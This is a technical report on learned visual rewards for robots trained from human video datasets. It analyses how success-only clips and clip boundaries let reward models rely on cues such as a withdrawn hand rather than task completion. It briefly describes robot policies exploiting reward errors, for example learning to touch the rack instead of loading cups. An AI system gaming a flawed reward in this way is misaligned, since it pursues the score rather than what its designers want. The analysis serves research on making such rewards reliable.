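# Success-only demonstrations and clip boundaries as sources of reward shortcuts

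## Rewards learned from video, and the two properties of clips at issue

Reinforcement learning trains a machine, called the agent, by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and over many attempts it changes its behaviour to increase the total. The rule by which the agent picks its next action is its policy, and the value of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from that point on. A robot learning to load a dishwasher might receive one point for each cup that ends up in the rack. These points are its only information about what its owner wants, so if it receives them for touching the rack, it will learn to touch the rack. Sutton and Barto, in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, therefore advise that a goal should specify what the designer wants to achieve, but not how to achieve it.

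A video game already keeps a score, but a robot in a kitchen has little more than camera images, so someone has to supply the reward. Engineers can write one by hand for each task. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of requiring a bowl to rest on a plate with the robot's gripper open. Such a reward is sparse because the robot receives it only once, at the end, and an untrained robot moving at random may never receive it. A dense reward guides the robot by rewarding each bit of progress, but *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans* (Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues, 2022) calls writing one laborious and error-prone, and the work has to be repeated for every new task.

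Videos of people doing housework offer a way round this. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (Verghese and Atkeson, 2026) observes that such videos are plentiful, whereas demonstrations in which a person steers the robot by remote control are expensive. The videos contain no motor commands for a robot to copy, but they can be used to train a learned visual reward, which is a model that scores images or video of an attempt at a task and takes the place of a hand-written reward. This model doesn't need motor commands, and its scoring might carry over from people to robots even where the movements do not. For example, *Robot Self-Improvement via Human Videos* (2026) describes a system in which value models pretrained on human video evaluate what a robot might have done differently at the point where it failed.

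### How a learned reward scores an attempt

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, write the general form of a reward model learned from video as $R_\theta(o_{1:T}; c) \rightarrow r_{1:T}$. The model takes the camera frames $o_1$ to $o_T$ of an attempt and an instruction $c$, such as "close the drawer", and returns a number for each frame; $\theta$ stands for what the model has learned. These numbers can be used in two ways. During training, the model scores each practice attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected score. During use, the policy can stay fixed and propose several actions, and the robot executes the one whose predicted outcome scores best. In both cases the robot searches for high scores. Practice tends to find errors in the reward, so an error that would hardly matter in a random sample of videos can matter a great deal.

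The simplest learned reward is a success detector, a model that judges whether a video shows that a stated task was accomplished. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) ask a model that handles both images and text a yes-or-no question, such as "Did the person successfully scoop the ice cream?"

Other rewards work from a goal image, a picture of the desired final state, such as a photograph of a made bed. *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) turns the current view $o$ and the goal image $g$ into lists of numbers, $\phi(o)$ and $\phi(g)$, and defines closeness to the goal as the negative distance between them, $S(o; g) = -\|\phi(o) - \phi(g)\|$. The reward for one step is the gain in closeness, $S(o_{t+1}; g) - S(o_t; g)$. If later steps are not discounted, the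 intermediate terms cancel when the rewards are added up over a whole attempt. The total is then the closeness of the last view minus that of the first, so it depends heavily on the final picture.

The model still has to learn which images are close to each other, and the timing of frames in a video can provide the labels without human annotation. A temporal-distance value is a score trained to reflect how many frames remain before the goal frame. For example, if the goal is the last frame of a 48-frame clip of a person screwing a lid onto a jar, that frame gets 0, the one before it gets −1, and the first gets −47. According to Verghese and Atkeson, this is the most common strategy for learning such signals from human video. It assumes that the passage of time reflects progress and that the chosen goal frame shows something worth reaching.

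All these scores must still work when the actor changes from a person to a robot. The embodiment gap is the difference in appearance and movement between the people in the training video and the robot being scored. For example, a person lifts a mug with fingers through the handle, while a robot with two flat fingers may pinch it by the rim. Alakuijala and colleagues hope to overcome the gap because the human footage is varied and objects obey the same physics whoever moves them. The gap will make much of the evidence harder to interpret, since a reward that misjudges a robot may do so only because its training video contained no robots.

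Most of the material comes from three collections of human video. *Ego4D* (Grauman, Westbury and colleagues, 2021) contains 3,670 hours of mostly unscripted daily life, recorded by 931 people in nine countries who wore cameras on their heads. The enlarged edition of EPIC-KITCHENS, described in *Rescaling Egocentric Vision* (Damen, Doughty and colleagues, 2022), contains 100 hours of unscripted activity in 45 kitchens, with marked start and end times for about 90,000 actions. *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense* (Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues, 2017) describes Something-Something, in which paid online workers act out short captions such as "Picking something up" in clips of two to six seconds.

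### Shortcuts and near-misses

A model trained on examples learns whatever features help it fit them, and these may not be the ones its designers intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of cows photographed on grass. If nearly every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, a model can detect cows there by detecting grass, but this method fails on a picture of a cow on a beach. Grass is a shortcut in this case, meaning a feature that predicts the training label well but does not reliably match the intended property when the model is used.

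*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) formally defines shortcuts for robots that follow instructions. Let $T$ be the instructed task and $Z$ a visual cue irrelevant to it. A shortcut is available when the two are statistically dependent in the training data, written $I_{\rm train}(T;Z) > 0$, so that seeing the cue gives some information about the task. The policy has taken the shortcut if it acts on $Z$ instead of $T$. The definition can be extended to rewards by replacing the task with the outcome of the attempt. The same test then applies, which is to show the cue without the outcome that always accompanied it in training and check which of the two the score follows. Computer vision has a long literature on shortcuts, but *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) notes that robotics has only recently begun to pay attention to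 them.

Near-misses are the case that breaks up the pairs for a reward. *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses* (2015) traces the term to Winston, who used it in 1970 for a negative example very similar to a positive one. Ideally the two differ in only one respect, so that the learner can tell which condition the category requires. In the narrower sense that matters for robots, a near-miss is an attempt that looks like a success in motion and final pose but lacks the required effect. For example, someone turns the key and walks off, but the door wasn't fully shut, so the bolt missed the frame. Liang and colleagues call this "motion without its effect". A dropped plate is also a failure, but it isn't a near-miss, because hardly anyone would mistake it for a success.

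### A drawer left ajar

Suppose a model has learned from many clips labelled "closing a drawer". In each clip, a hand comes into view, pushes the drawer shut and withdraws, and then the clip ends. A robot then tries the task. Its gripper pushes and withdraws, but a ladle has caught at the back and the drawer stays two centimetres open. The arm moved correctly and stopped where it should, so the final image differs from a successful one only by a dark strip above the drawer front.

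There are two different reasons to fear that the reward will pay for it.

The first property is that training clips contain almost no failed attempts. Verghese and Atkeson state that large human video datasets "generally only contain successful demonstrations", and they warn that a method which attends to the wrong features may reward attempts that resemble the demonstrations without achieving the same effect. Du and colleagues likewise describe earlier rewards learned from human video as relying on footage of successful behaviour. Success-only data, meaning clips in which nearly every attempt achieves the task in its label, also exist outside human video. Tian and colleagues explain that robot failures take time and risk damage, and that researchers collecting expert demonstrations for imitation filter out the failures they do record. *DenseReward* (2026) still describes other reward datasets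 as consisting primarily of successful demonstrations.

The claim needs the word "almost" because Something-Something contains classes in which people only pretend to do a thing. Goyal and colleagues added these classes because they expected networks to "cheat" by using cues such as hand position. Unscripted footage can also include mishaps. *The EPIC-KITCHENS Dataset* (Damen, Doughty and colleagues, 2020) lists changes of mind and unexpected surprises among the benefits of filming people in their own kitchens. However, such moments may not be labelled as failures in the data a model receives.

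Every successful clip also contains unfinished states. Shortly before the drawer shuts, it is two centimetres open, and a temporal-distance value places that frame below the last one. This is the best reason to think that a model may learn more from success-only data than the name suggests. But in that frame the hand is still on the drawer. The clips show an open drawer with no hand near it only at the start, when the drawer is open wide. They never show the drawer nearly shut with the hand gone. A model that relies on the gap and a model that relies on the hand both fit the clips, but only the first will score that missing state correctly.

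The other reason for concern is where the clips stop. A clip boundary is the start or end time at which someone cut a longer recording, or at which a recording stopped. The claim is that these boundaries fall around completion, so a learned reward can respond to how the ending looks instead of to success. In the drawer clips, the withdrawn hand is an end-of-clip cue, meaning something visible at the end of most training clips that is not itself the completion of the task. A pause in motion, or the camera turning towards the next job, might equally be such a cue. How closely the cue coincides with completion depends on how the clips are cut and on the training method. Alakuijala and colleagues mention demonstrators who idle in front of the camera after finishing, and Verghese and Atkeson found clip times inaccurate enough to need trimming. The method of Ma and colleagues weakens the link,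 intentionally or not, because it draws shorter stretches from each video and treats the last frame of any stretch as a goal.

The two claims describe separate problems, although the drawer left ajar involves both. A collection could contain only successes but cut them at random moments, so that some clips stop with the hand still resting on a closed drawer. The ending would then be a much weaker cue to success, but the model would still never have seen a failed closing. Another collection could include plenty of failures, each stopping at the fumble with the hand in view, while the successes run on until the hand has left. This would supply the negative examples whose absence is the first problem, but a model could still separate successes from failures perfectly by whether the hand is in view at the end, without using any information about the drawer.

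The two faults should also produce different errors. A reward that credits the withdrawn hand should score a drawer left ajar too high, and a closed drawer too low if the gripper still rests against it. If the reward merely never learned how much a small gap matters, there is no reason to expect the second error.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Documentation of how people recorded, cut and labelled the collections can establish whether the two properties are present, though not how they affect a model. The training methods determine how the last frame enters into the quantity that the model learns to predict. Reasoning from these two sources can show that a shortcut is available, but not that a given model has taken it, because models also come with assumptions and earlier training.

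Recognition tests measure whether a model can tell failed from completed actions in videos of people. Their advantage is that they avoid the embodiment gap. But they use finished recordings, so they don't show how well the model's scores work as rewards when a robot practises with them.

Experiments in which robots learn from these rewards do show that, as well as the consequence that matters in practice, but they are harder to interpret. As Liang and colleagues point out, a robot's performance depends on the reward, the learning algorithm and the control system together, so a robot's failure to improve does not prove that the training clips are at fault. The robot may have had too little practice, or the reward may have been inaccurate because the video showed a metal arm.

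Benchmarks avoid some of this by scoring recorded attempts without training anything, but their usefulness then depends on the measure. A common one checks whether later frames of a successful demonstration receive higher scores. Any score that rises with time will pass, including one that only counts seconds. Tian and colleagues instead compare the model's ranking of whole attempts with human judgements. This can expose a reward that scores failed attempts too highly, although a wrong ranking does not by itself show which cue caused the error.

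To investigate what causes the errors, an experimenter has to change the training data, either by adding failed attempts or by moving the points where the clips end, and see whether the errors go away. This is the closest thing to evidence about causes, provided the experimenter changes one property at a time. Adding failures that also end differently from the successes would change both properties.

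## How Ego4D, EPIC-KITCHENS and Something-Something were recorded, cut and labelled

For Something-Something, the researchers wrote the captions first and then paid people to film them. For EPIC-KITCHENS and Ego4D, people filmed their daily activities, and someone described the footage afterwards. This order largely determines what happens to failed attempts. When a Something-Something worker fails to do what the caption says, the clip doesn't match and a checker can reject it, unless the researchers wrote a separate caption for that failure. A cook's failure in their own kitchen stays in the recording, and what a model learns from it depends on how the annotator describes it.

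### Something-Something: filming to a caption

Goyal and colleagues recruited 1,133 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid for small online tasks. Each worker picked caption templates from a list on the project's platform, chose objects, filmed the actions, uploaded the videos and typed the objects' names into the blanks. Software checked properties such as a video's length and whether it was unique, and then a human operator checked every submission for correctness. Operators could reject some or all of a worker's videos and explain what was wrong. The collection has 108,499 clips in 174 classes, and the average clip lasts 4.03 seconds.

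Nobody marked start and end times in this procedure, so each clip starts and stops where the worker's recording does. A worker who films a drawer closing has little reason to keep recording once it is shut, so the clips probably end soon after the action is complete. This is a guess based on the procedure, not a measurement, and it can't apply to actions that have no point of completion, such as "Holding [something]", the largest class with 986 clips.

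The platform presented templates for similar actions together, such as putting something behind an object and only pretending to put it there. This encouraged workers to film several actions with the same object, so that the object would not reveal the class. The pretended actions, which are deliberate near-misses in Winston's sense, are meant to keep models from relying on hand position. They also require models to detect whether the object is there at all. Goyal and colleagues compare this to asking a child to tell genuine actions from false ones.

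The class list contains at least 25 classes whose captions mention pretending, trying or failing:

| What the caption names | Classes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pretending | 19 | closing, opening, picking up, pouring from an empty container |
| Pretending or failing, within one class | 2 | twisting something, wiping something off |
| Trying or failing | 4 | attaching something that doesn't stick, bending something unbendable, pouring and missing, inserting something that doesn't fit |

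Several other classes describe a missing or short-lived effect without using any of these words. In one, workers pull two ends of an object and nothing happens. In another, they stand up an object that cannot stay upright, and it falls over. The class most like the drawer left ajar is "Plugging [something] into [something] but pulling it right out as you remove your hand". The hand goes in and withdraws as it would after a success, but the plug is out, so a model that relied on the withdrawn hand would get this class wrong.

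These 25 classes are about 14% of the total. The average class has 620 clips, so if they are of average size they hold about 15,500 clips. The true number could be anywhere from roughly 1,900 to 24,700, because the smallest class in the collection has 77 clips and the largest has 986.

Nearly all clips in Something-Something are "success-only" in the sense that they show what their own labels describe. A clip captioned "Pretending to close [something] without actually closing it" passes the operator's check because the worker pretended successfully. Such clips can serve as failures when teaching a model what closing means, provided the training method uses the captions. A model trained without captions, with the last frame of every clip treated as a goal, would learn that an open drawer is a goal too.

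The pretended actions are also imperfect substitutes for real failures. A person who pretends to put a cup down carries it away again, so the final frame shows no cup on the table, but someone who puts it down carelessly may leave it there, tipped over. Folding, covering and stacking have no pretended versions. The operator's check also tends to filter out accidental failures. If a drawer jammed while a worker was filming "Closing [something]", the worker would probably film it again, and if not, the operator should have rejected the clip. The failures in Something-Something are therefore mostly ones that somebody thought of in advance.

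### EPIC-KITCHENS: the cook's own commentary

The first edition of EPIC-KITCHENS contains 55 hours of video, which 32 volunteers in four cities recorded in 2017. In *Scaling Egocentric Vision*, Damen, Doughty and colleagues (2018) asked each volunteer to wear a head-mounted camera on every visit to the kitchen for three consecutive days. The volunteers stayed alone in the room, and switched the camera on just before going in and off only before leaving. *EPIC-KITCHENS VISOR Benchmark* (2022), which adds outlines of objects to the enlarged 100-hour edition, describes the same rule for starting and stopping. The recordings therefore end when someone leaves the room, regardless of whether a task is finished. Annotators set the relevant boundaries later, when they marked the individual actions.

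After finishing all their recordings, the EPIC-KITCHENS volunteers watched them and spoke a commentary into a hand-held recorder. The written instructions called for present-tense verbs and pairs such as "wash carrot", and allowed volunteers to mention a long action again while it continued. They did not require volunteers to say whether an action had worked. According to *EPIC-KITCHENS VISOR Benchmark*, the finished label consists of the video file, the start and end times, the short description, and the verb and noun classes, so it has no field for success either.

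Damen and colleagues chose the volunteers as narrators because they had performed the actions and knew what they had been trying to do. This is usually an advantage, but it can hide failures, because someone who meant to close a drawer may say "close drawer" whether or not it shut. One published transcript extract has "tie the bag" followed immediately by "tie the bag again". The volunteer might have tied another knot, or retied the first one after it came undone. The labels don't distinguish between these cases, and both entries would count as examples of tying.

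The commentary also leaves out some actions. Damen and colleagues noticed that people mentioned opening things more often than closing them, and thought this was because their attention had already moved on to the next goal. This matters for the drawer example because people plausibly paid least attention to the closings they didn't mention, and an inattentive person is more likely to leave a drawer ajar.

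#### Four annotators and a union

Speech gives only a rough time for an action. In their longer 2020 paper, Damen and colleagues compared the time of each remark with the interval that annotators later marked for the action it described. They found that 57.4% of remarks fell inside their own interval, 18.5% came before it and 24.1% came after it. In addition, 30.6% fell inside the interval of a different action. Clips cut around the remarks alone will therefore often show the wrong action.

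The researchers therefore paid workers on Mechanical Turk to set the start and end times. Four workers marked each action, after a tutorial based on the researchers' earlier work on temporal bounds. An action had to last at least half a second and could not start before the one preceding it, but it could overlap with it. A worker who could not see the action could say so. To combine the four answers, the researchers measured the agreement between two intervals $A$ and $B$ by their intersection over union, which is the time they share divided by the time they cover together:

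$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is the time two intervals share divided by the total time they cover, so it is 1 for identical intervals and 0 for intervals that do not overlap. For each action, the researchers picked the worker with the highest average agreement with the group, then the worker whose interval overlapped most with the first worker's. If the two intervals had an IoU above 0.5, the final clip ran from the earlier start to the later end. Otherwise, they used the first worker's interval. For example, if the two intervals for "close drawer" run from 10.0 to 13.0 seconds and from 10.4 to 13.8 seconds, they share 2.6 seconds and together cover 3.8, so the IoU is 0.68 and the clip runs from 10.0 to 13.8.

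This rule can lengthen a clip but never shorten it, and when two workers disagree about the end, it uses the later one. Damen and colleagues considered five other rules. Four of them used the mean times, the median times, the shortest interval or the longest interval, and these let careless answers distort the result. The fifth used the single best worker, which did well but sometimes cut clips too tightly. Merging raised the average clip length from 3.5 to 3.7 seconds, so it can have moved the end by at most about 0.2 seconds on average.

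The researchers' standard for correct boundaries allowed more slack. They inspected 300 random samples and found boundary errors in 5.7%. A clip passed if it enclosed the whole action and any extra frames did not belong to another action, so a clip in which the drawer shuts and the hand then drops out of view for a second would pass. This supports the second claim for EPIC-KITCHENS, because people cut the clips to end at completion or a little after it, and the rules tolerate a late ending more readily than an early one. Clips do not necessarily end with an idle hand, however. Almost a quarter of the 39,564 clips overlap with another action, so the final frames may show the other hand already reaching for a pan.

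### What counts as the end of an action

Agreement among annotators means little if they define the end of an action differently. *Trespassing the Boundaries*, a 2017 paper by Moltisanti, Wray and colleagues at the University of Bristol, examined whether they do, using three older collections of first-person video, BEOID, GTEA Gaze+ and CMU. Most visual rewards are trained on other collections, so the figures don't carry over directly, but the annotators' task was the same.

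Many of the existing clip boundaries followed the hands, with the clip starting in the first frame where the hands were visible and stopping in the last. Others enclosed only the physical interaction with the object. One clip of pouring showed little more than the liquid flowing, while another included picking up the container and putting it back. Two clips from the same collection, both of someone cutting a pepper, lasted 3 and 80 seconds because one showed a single slice and the other the whole pepper.

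If annotators end a clip at the last visible hand, the final frame shows a hand at the edge of the picture, about to leave, rather than the empty scene in the drawer example. A model could still use the hand's position instead of the state of the drawer. But this cue would change if the annotators followed a different convention for ending clips.

Moltisanti and colleagues proposed the Rubicon Boundaries, a convention for where clips start and end, named after a psychological model of action. Each clip has two phases. The pre-actional phase is the last preparatory movement before the goal, such as reaching for the handle of a fridge. The actional phase is the movement that achieves the goal, such as pulling the door open. The clip ends when the goal is achieved, even if the hand is still on the handle.

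To test the Rubicon rules, the researchers asked five people to mark several actions in a BEOID video knowing only the name of each action, and asked another group to mark the same actions using the rules. The average IoU between pairs of annotators was 0.63 without the rules and 0.83 with them. For two four-second clips, an IoU of 0.63 means that one starts about 0.9 seconds after the other, which is enough time for a hand to let go of a drawer and leave the picture. An IoU of 0.83 means a shift of about 0.4 seconds.

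The rules brought only a marginal improvement among paid online workers, the kind of people who set the boundaries for EPIC-KITCHENS. The researchers collected 45 answers of each sort for two actions. Only a quarter of the workers correctly answered the test questions about what the two phases were, whereas the Bristol students had applied the same definitions without help.

#### When the boundaries shift

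The researchers then tested whether clip boundaries affect how well a model names the action in a clip. They trained two recognition systems on the original clips, one using hand-designed descriptions of movement and the other using a neural network that combined still frames with motion. They tested both on the original clips and on altered versions, which started or stopped up to two seconds earlier or later but still had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the original. The table shows the percentage of clips each system named correctly and the drop in percentage points.

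| System | Collection | Original clips | Shifted clips | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement features | BEOID | 85.3 | 75.4 | 9.9 |
| Movement features | CMU | 54.9 | 52.8 | 2.1 |
| Movement features | GTEA Gaze+ | 45.4 | 43.3 | 2.1 |
| Neural network | BEOID | 93.5 | 83.8 | 9.7 |
| Neural network | CMU | 76.0 | 71.7 | 4.3 |
| Neural network | GTEA Gaze+ | 61.2 | 59.6 | 1.6 |

The drop was largest for BEOID, which had the tightest and most consistent boundaries. Moltisanti and colleagues warn against reading the small drop for GTEA Gaze+ as robustness. The dataset's boundaries were already so inconsistent that shifting them did not change the clips in any systematic direction. When three people marked the boundaries again under the Rubicon rules, the neural network's accuracy rose from 61.2% to 65.6%.

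On BEOID, training on both original and shifted clips raised the network's accuracy on shifted clips from 83.8% to 86.6% but lowered it on the originals from 93.5% to 92.3%. On GTEA Gaze+, the same training lowered accuracy on both, from 61.2% to 57.9% on the originals and from 59.6% to 58.1% on shifted clips.

The experiment shows that the output of models from that period depended on where a person chose to cut, even when most of the action was still in view. Both systems are old, though, and they named actions without judging whether they succeeded. A misplaced boundary could affect a reward differently, since a reward may take its goal from the last frame alone.

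#### HD-EPIC

*HD-EPIC* (Perrett, Darkhalil and colleagues, 2025), a newer collection from many of the same researchers, contains 41 hours of unscripted video from nine kitchens, intended for testing models, not training them. At least three annotators marked when each narrated action "starts and concludes". The researchers ranked annotators by their average agreement with the others on the three actions where that agreement was lowest, so that one good answer could not make up for several careless ones. They again merged the intervals of the two highest-ranked annotators if the IoU exceeded 0.5. If agreement within a batch of ten actions stayed below 0.3, up to three new annotators tried again, and after that the researchers had the batch marked by hand. The dataset has 59,454 actions with an average length of 2.0 seconds.

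That average is much shorter than the 3.7 seconds of EPIC-KITCHENS. The participants in HD-EPIC described their actions in finer detail, and finer actions take less time, so the shorter average doesn't show that the newer boundaries are tighter.

The descriptions also include more than the older ones, because Perrett and colleagues asked participants to say what they did and, where relevant, how and why. They extracted a "how" from 16,004 descriptions and a "why" from 11,540. A stated purpose would let someone compare what a person wanted with what the video shows, although the annotators did not do this. To track drawers and cupboards, the team built a digital copy of each kitchen, matched descriptions such as "open drawer" to the right drawer, and updated its state from the description. If a participant said they had closed a drawer that was still slightly open, the copy would presumably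 record it as closed.

Annotators marked every time a person moved a loose object, drawing a box around it at the start of the movement and another at the end. These boxes do not depend on what the participant said, so they could show, for example, that a spoon ended up beside the pot instead of in it.

### Ego4D: a sentence, eight seconds and three frames

Grauman and colleagues recorded Ego4D through 14 teams, each of which recruited its own participants. The teams gave most participants some direction but no script. They looked for people whose ordinary lives would cover a range of activities, and asked them to keep the camera on for long stretches so that what they did would unfold naturally. Some teams gave more direction. Facebook's research laboratory contributed 400 hours from mock apartments and shops, where participants worked through everyday scenarios such as shopping and cooking.

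The Ego4D teams reviewed their footage after recording it, but they didn't check whether the actions succeeded. Reviewers at Bristol checked lighting, setting and viewpoint, and all the teams had to protect the privacy of people in the videos. They had no captions to compare the actions with, as the operators of Something-Something did. If most of the recorded actions are successful, the choice of participants is a more likely cause than the review. Carnegie Mellon University recorded more than 500 hours in the Pittsburgh area, largely of skilled workers such as carpenters and mechanics, who tend to succeed at the tasks they do for a living.

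Ego4D's descriptions were written by annotators who had not recorded the videos. Two annotators independently watched each stretch of up to five minutes, pausing whenever something happened to write a sentence about it. They were told to imagine describing the video to a friend on the phone who could not see it. Unlike EPIC-KITCHENS volunteers, who knew what they had meant to do, these annotators had only the video to go on. If someone tried to close a drawer but left it ajar, an annotator might write that the person closes the drawer, or that the person pushes it. The second description would be true even though the attempt failed. How often this happens is unknown.

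Each narration sentence in Ego4D has a single timestamp, with no start or end time. Most of Ego4D therefore has no clip boundaries until a researcher using the data decides how much video to take around each sentence.

#### The PRE, PNR and POST frames

The part of Ego4D about hands and objects has more detailed annotations. Grauman and colleagues rated types of activity from 0 to 3 by how likely they were to show hands at work on objects, with watching television at 0 and carpentry at 3, and drew more video from those that rated higher. For every sentence about such an interaction, they cut an eight-second clip centred on the time of the sentence. This produced 88,585 clips. An annotator read the sentence, played the clip back and forth, and picked three frames:

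- The point of no return, or PNR, is the frame in which a change of state begins that cannot easily be reversed.
- The PRE frame is any earlier frame in which the relevant objects are fully visible.
- The POST frame is any later frame in which they are fully visible and the completed change can be seen.

The annotators picked the point of no return (PNR) first because it was the least ambiguous of the three. The scheme follows the same psychological model as the Rubicon Boundaries. The model's three transition points are the start of the preparatory movement, the PNR and the achievement of the goal. The PNR is therefore distinct from the moment of success.

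One of Grauman and colleagues' examples, a person cutting a piece of wood in half, shows the difference between the point of no return (PNR) and completion. The PNR is the moment the change begins, here when the saw first cuts into the wood. A person who gives up halfway has passed it, as has one who finishes, so a reward that treated the PNR as completion would credit both.

The POST frame is closer to completion, but its definition lets annotators choose among several frames. One annotator might pick the moment the wood separates, and another a frame two seconds later, when the saw lies on the bench. Both frames show the completed change, but the hands are in different positions. If annotators tended to wait until the hands were out of the way, POST frames would contain their own end-of-clip cue. Annotators have some reason to wait, because the objects must be fully visible.

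Each eight-second clip ends four seconds after the timestamp of its narration sentence, whatever is happening then. Most PNR frames fall near the middle and most POST frames shortly after, so the change is usually over well before the clip ends, and the remaining seconds may already show the next action. In long repetitive work such as knitting, the change is still going on when the clip stops. The claim that clips end around completion is therefore wrong for these clips, though cutting them at the POST frame could make it true.

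The annotations also allow for clips without any change of state. Grauman and colleagues made these a separate category in one of their tests, in which a model classifies the type of change in a clip. But a clip without a change doesn't necessarily show a failure. It might show someone carrying a plate across the room, with no intention of changing it. Du and colleagues used the state-change annotations to construct "successful" and "unsuccessful" sequences for their success detector, so a sequence can likewise count as "unsuccessful" even if nobody in it failed at what they were doing.

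### Failed attempts without a count

The annotation records for EPIC-KITCHENS and Ego4D contain counts of verbs, nouns, hands, tools and objects, but no count of failed attempts. The claim that these datasets mostly show successful actions is therefore based on reports from researchers who have used them, such as Verghese and Atkeson, and on the reasonable expectation that adults usually succeed at everyday tasks. The evidence for Something-Something is better, because an operator checked each submission and the failures are identified in the captions.

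*EgoOops* (2024), a collection that includes deliberate mistakes, gives some idea of what an actual count of mistakes might find. Four graduate students carried out tasks from written instructions while wearing a head-mounted camera. In five of the ten recordings of each task, they made mistakes on purpose. They were supposed to avoid mistakes in the other five, but those recordings still contain careless errors. The students knew that the experiment was about mistakes, or at least that half of their recordings were. It would be surprising if people cooking at home, with nobody asking them to be careful, made none.

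Checking 300 clips for whether the action succeeded would give a rough estimate of the failure rate without much work. Damen and colleagues already checked 300 samples for label errors. If all 300 actions succeeded, the true failure rate would be below about 1% with 95% confidence, since a higher rate would very probably have produced at least one failure in the sample. Even 1% of the roughly 90,000 actions in the enlarged EPIC-KITCHENS would be 900 failed attempts. Because the labels don't record outcomes, many of these would count as examples of the action the person meant to complete.

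## How reward-learning methods use the end of a clip

Whether a late cut or an unlabelled failure affects a reward depends on what the training method uses from each clip. If the method always uses the last frame as its goal, the reward depends on when annotators tend to end clips, an effect that is much weaker when the goal can come from anywhere in the clip. In both cases, the reward can learn to distinguish failed endings from successful ones only if training compares them at some step.

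The founding methods of this approach date from 2020 to 2024. Researchers still used three of them, VIP, LIV and R3M, as baselines or ready-made image encoders in 2025 and 2026.

### Predicting the time left

Alakuijala and colleagues call their method HOLD, for Human Offline Learned Distances. Its network $d_\theta$ looks at two frames of the same clip and predicts how many frames apart they are. Training minimises the squared error over all such pairs:

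$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\sum_{\delta=1}^{T_i-t}\left(d_\theta(s^i_t,\,s^i_{t+\delta})-\delta\right)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of clips, $T_i$ the number of frames in clip $i$, $s^i_t$ the $t$-th frame of that clip, $\delta$ the true gap in frames, and $\theta$ the network's parameters. The later frame of each pair serves as the goal. Because $\delta$ covers the gap to every later frame, the last frame has no special role in the loss. Late frames serve as goals more often, though, because more frames come before them. In a clip of 45 frames, the average length in HOLD's training data, the last frame is the goal in about 4% of pairs, and the goal falls in the last fifth of the clip in 36%.

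Under this loss, a frame is worse only if it is further from the goal in time. A clip that ends with the drawer ajar produces training pairs like any other clip, with the ajar drawer as the goal.

Clip endings still leave a trace, because some people go on recording after they have finished. Suppose the last ten frames of a clip all show a closed drawer and no hand. The gaps between these frames range from 1 to 9, but the pairs look identical, so the best the network can do is predict their average, which is 3.7. It then puts a closed drawer 3.7 frames away from a closed drawer. Alakuijala and colleagues correct for this when they turn the distance into a reward:

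$$r=-\frac{\max\left(0,\;d_\theta(s_{t+1},g)-d_\theta(g,g)\right)}{c}$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the view after the robot's latest action, $g$ is the goal image and $c$ is a constant that sets the scale. Subtracting $d_\theta(g,g)$ gives the goal view a reward of zero, and the maximum stops any other view from earning more. This removes the offset but does not affect whether the network recognises late frames by the drawer or by the absent hand.

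A second version of HOLD learns a list of numbers $f(s)$ for each frame and requires that

$$\|f(s)-f(s_p)\|^2+m<\|f(s)-f(s_n)\|^2$$

where $s_p$ is a frame within 0.2 seconds of $s$, $s_n$ is a frame more than 0.4 seconds away, and $m$ is a safety margin. This version has no goal during training. A goal image comes in only when a robot starts to practise.

Alakuijala and colleagues used the last frame to decide when to stop training. They checked on held-out clips how well the predicted distance to the last frame put the other frames in order, and kept the model that did best. Any feature that marks the approach of the ending helps on this test, whether or not it relates to the task. The best model reached a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 means perfect order. The regression models misjudged the time between frames by about 1.5 seconds on average, in clips that last about four seconds.

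#### What happens to the pretended actions

HOLD's training clips come from the second edition of Something-Something, which has 220,847 clips in 174 classes. Alakuijala and colleagues did not use the class labels in training the distance, and they mention no excluded classes. People who pretend to close something therefore appear in the data on the same terms as people who close it. (One version of the network had learned to classify these clips beforehand, so the labels did influence its starting point.)

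Including the clips of pretended closings does no harm in itself, since the goal image for a robot will show the drawer shut, but it also does little good. Both frames of a pair always come from the same clip, so the regression never compares the open drawer at the end of a pretended closing with the shut drawer at the end of a real one. The training and validation sets also contain only 62 real drawer closings.

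### A goal anywhere in the clip, or always at its end

VIP, for Value-Implicit Pre-training, is the method behind the closeness score $S(o;g)$ that Ma and colleagues use to compare a view with a goal image. They start from a reinforcement learning problem in which a person tries to reach a goal frame and loses one point for every step on the way. Solving it directly would require the person's actions, which video does not record. They therefore convert it into a problem about values alone, in which the actions drop out. The loss is

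$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{g}\Big[(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{o_0}\big[-S(o_0;g)\big]+\log\mathbb{E}_{(o,o')}\big[\exp\big(S(o;g)+1-\gamma S(o';g)\big)\big]\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over random draws. The frame $g$ is the goal, $o_0$ is the first frame of the stretch of video in use, $o$ and $o'$ are neighbouring frames, and $\phi$ is the image network that determines $S$. The discount $\gamma$, set to 0.98, makes distant steps count a little less. (The signs here follow the paper's pseudocode; its printed formula has the two distances inside the exponential reversed.)

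The $o_0$ term pulls the first frame towards the goal. The logarithm term penalises any frame whose score is better than one step behind the next frame's score. Together they make the network arrange the frames of a stretch in order, each a little closer to the goal than the last.

VIP uses the last frame of a random stretch of the clip as its goal, so any frame after the first can be the goal. Ma and colleagues do not give the probabilities, but suppose that the stretch is equally likely to start anywhere in the clip and equally likely to end anywhere after that. In a clip of 60 frames, the average in their data, the clip's last frame would then be the goal about 8% of the time, and the goal would come from the last fifth of the clip about half the time. The exact position of the cut therefore matters little for VIP, but idle time before the cut could still matter.

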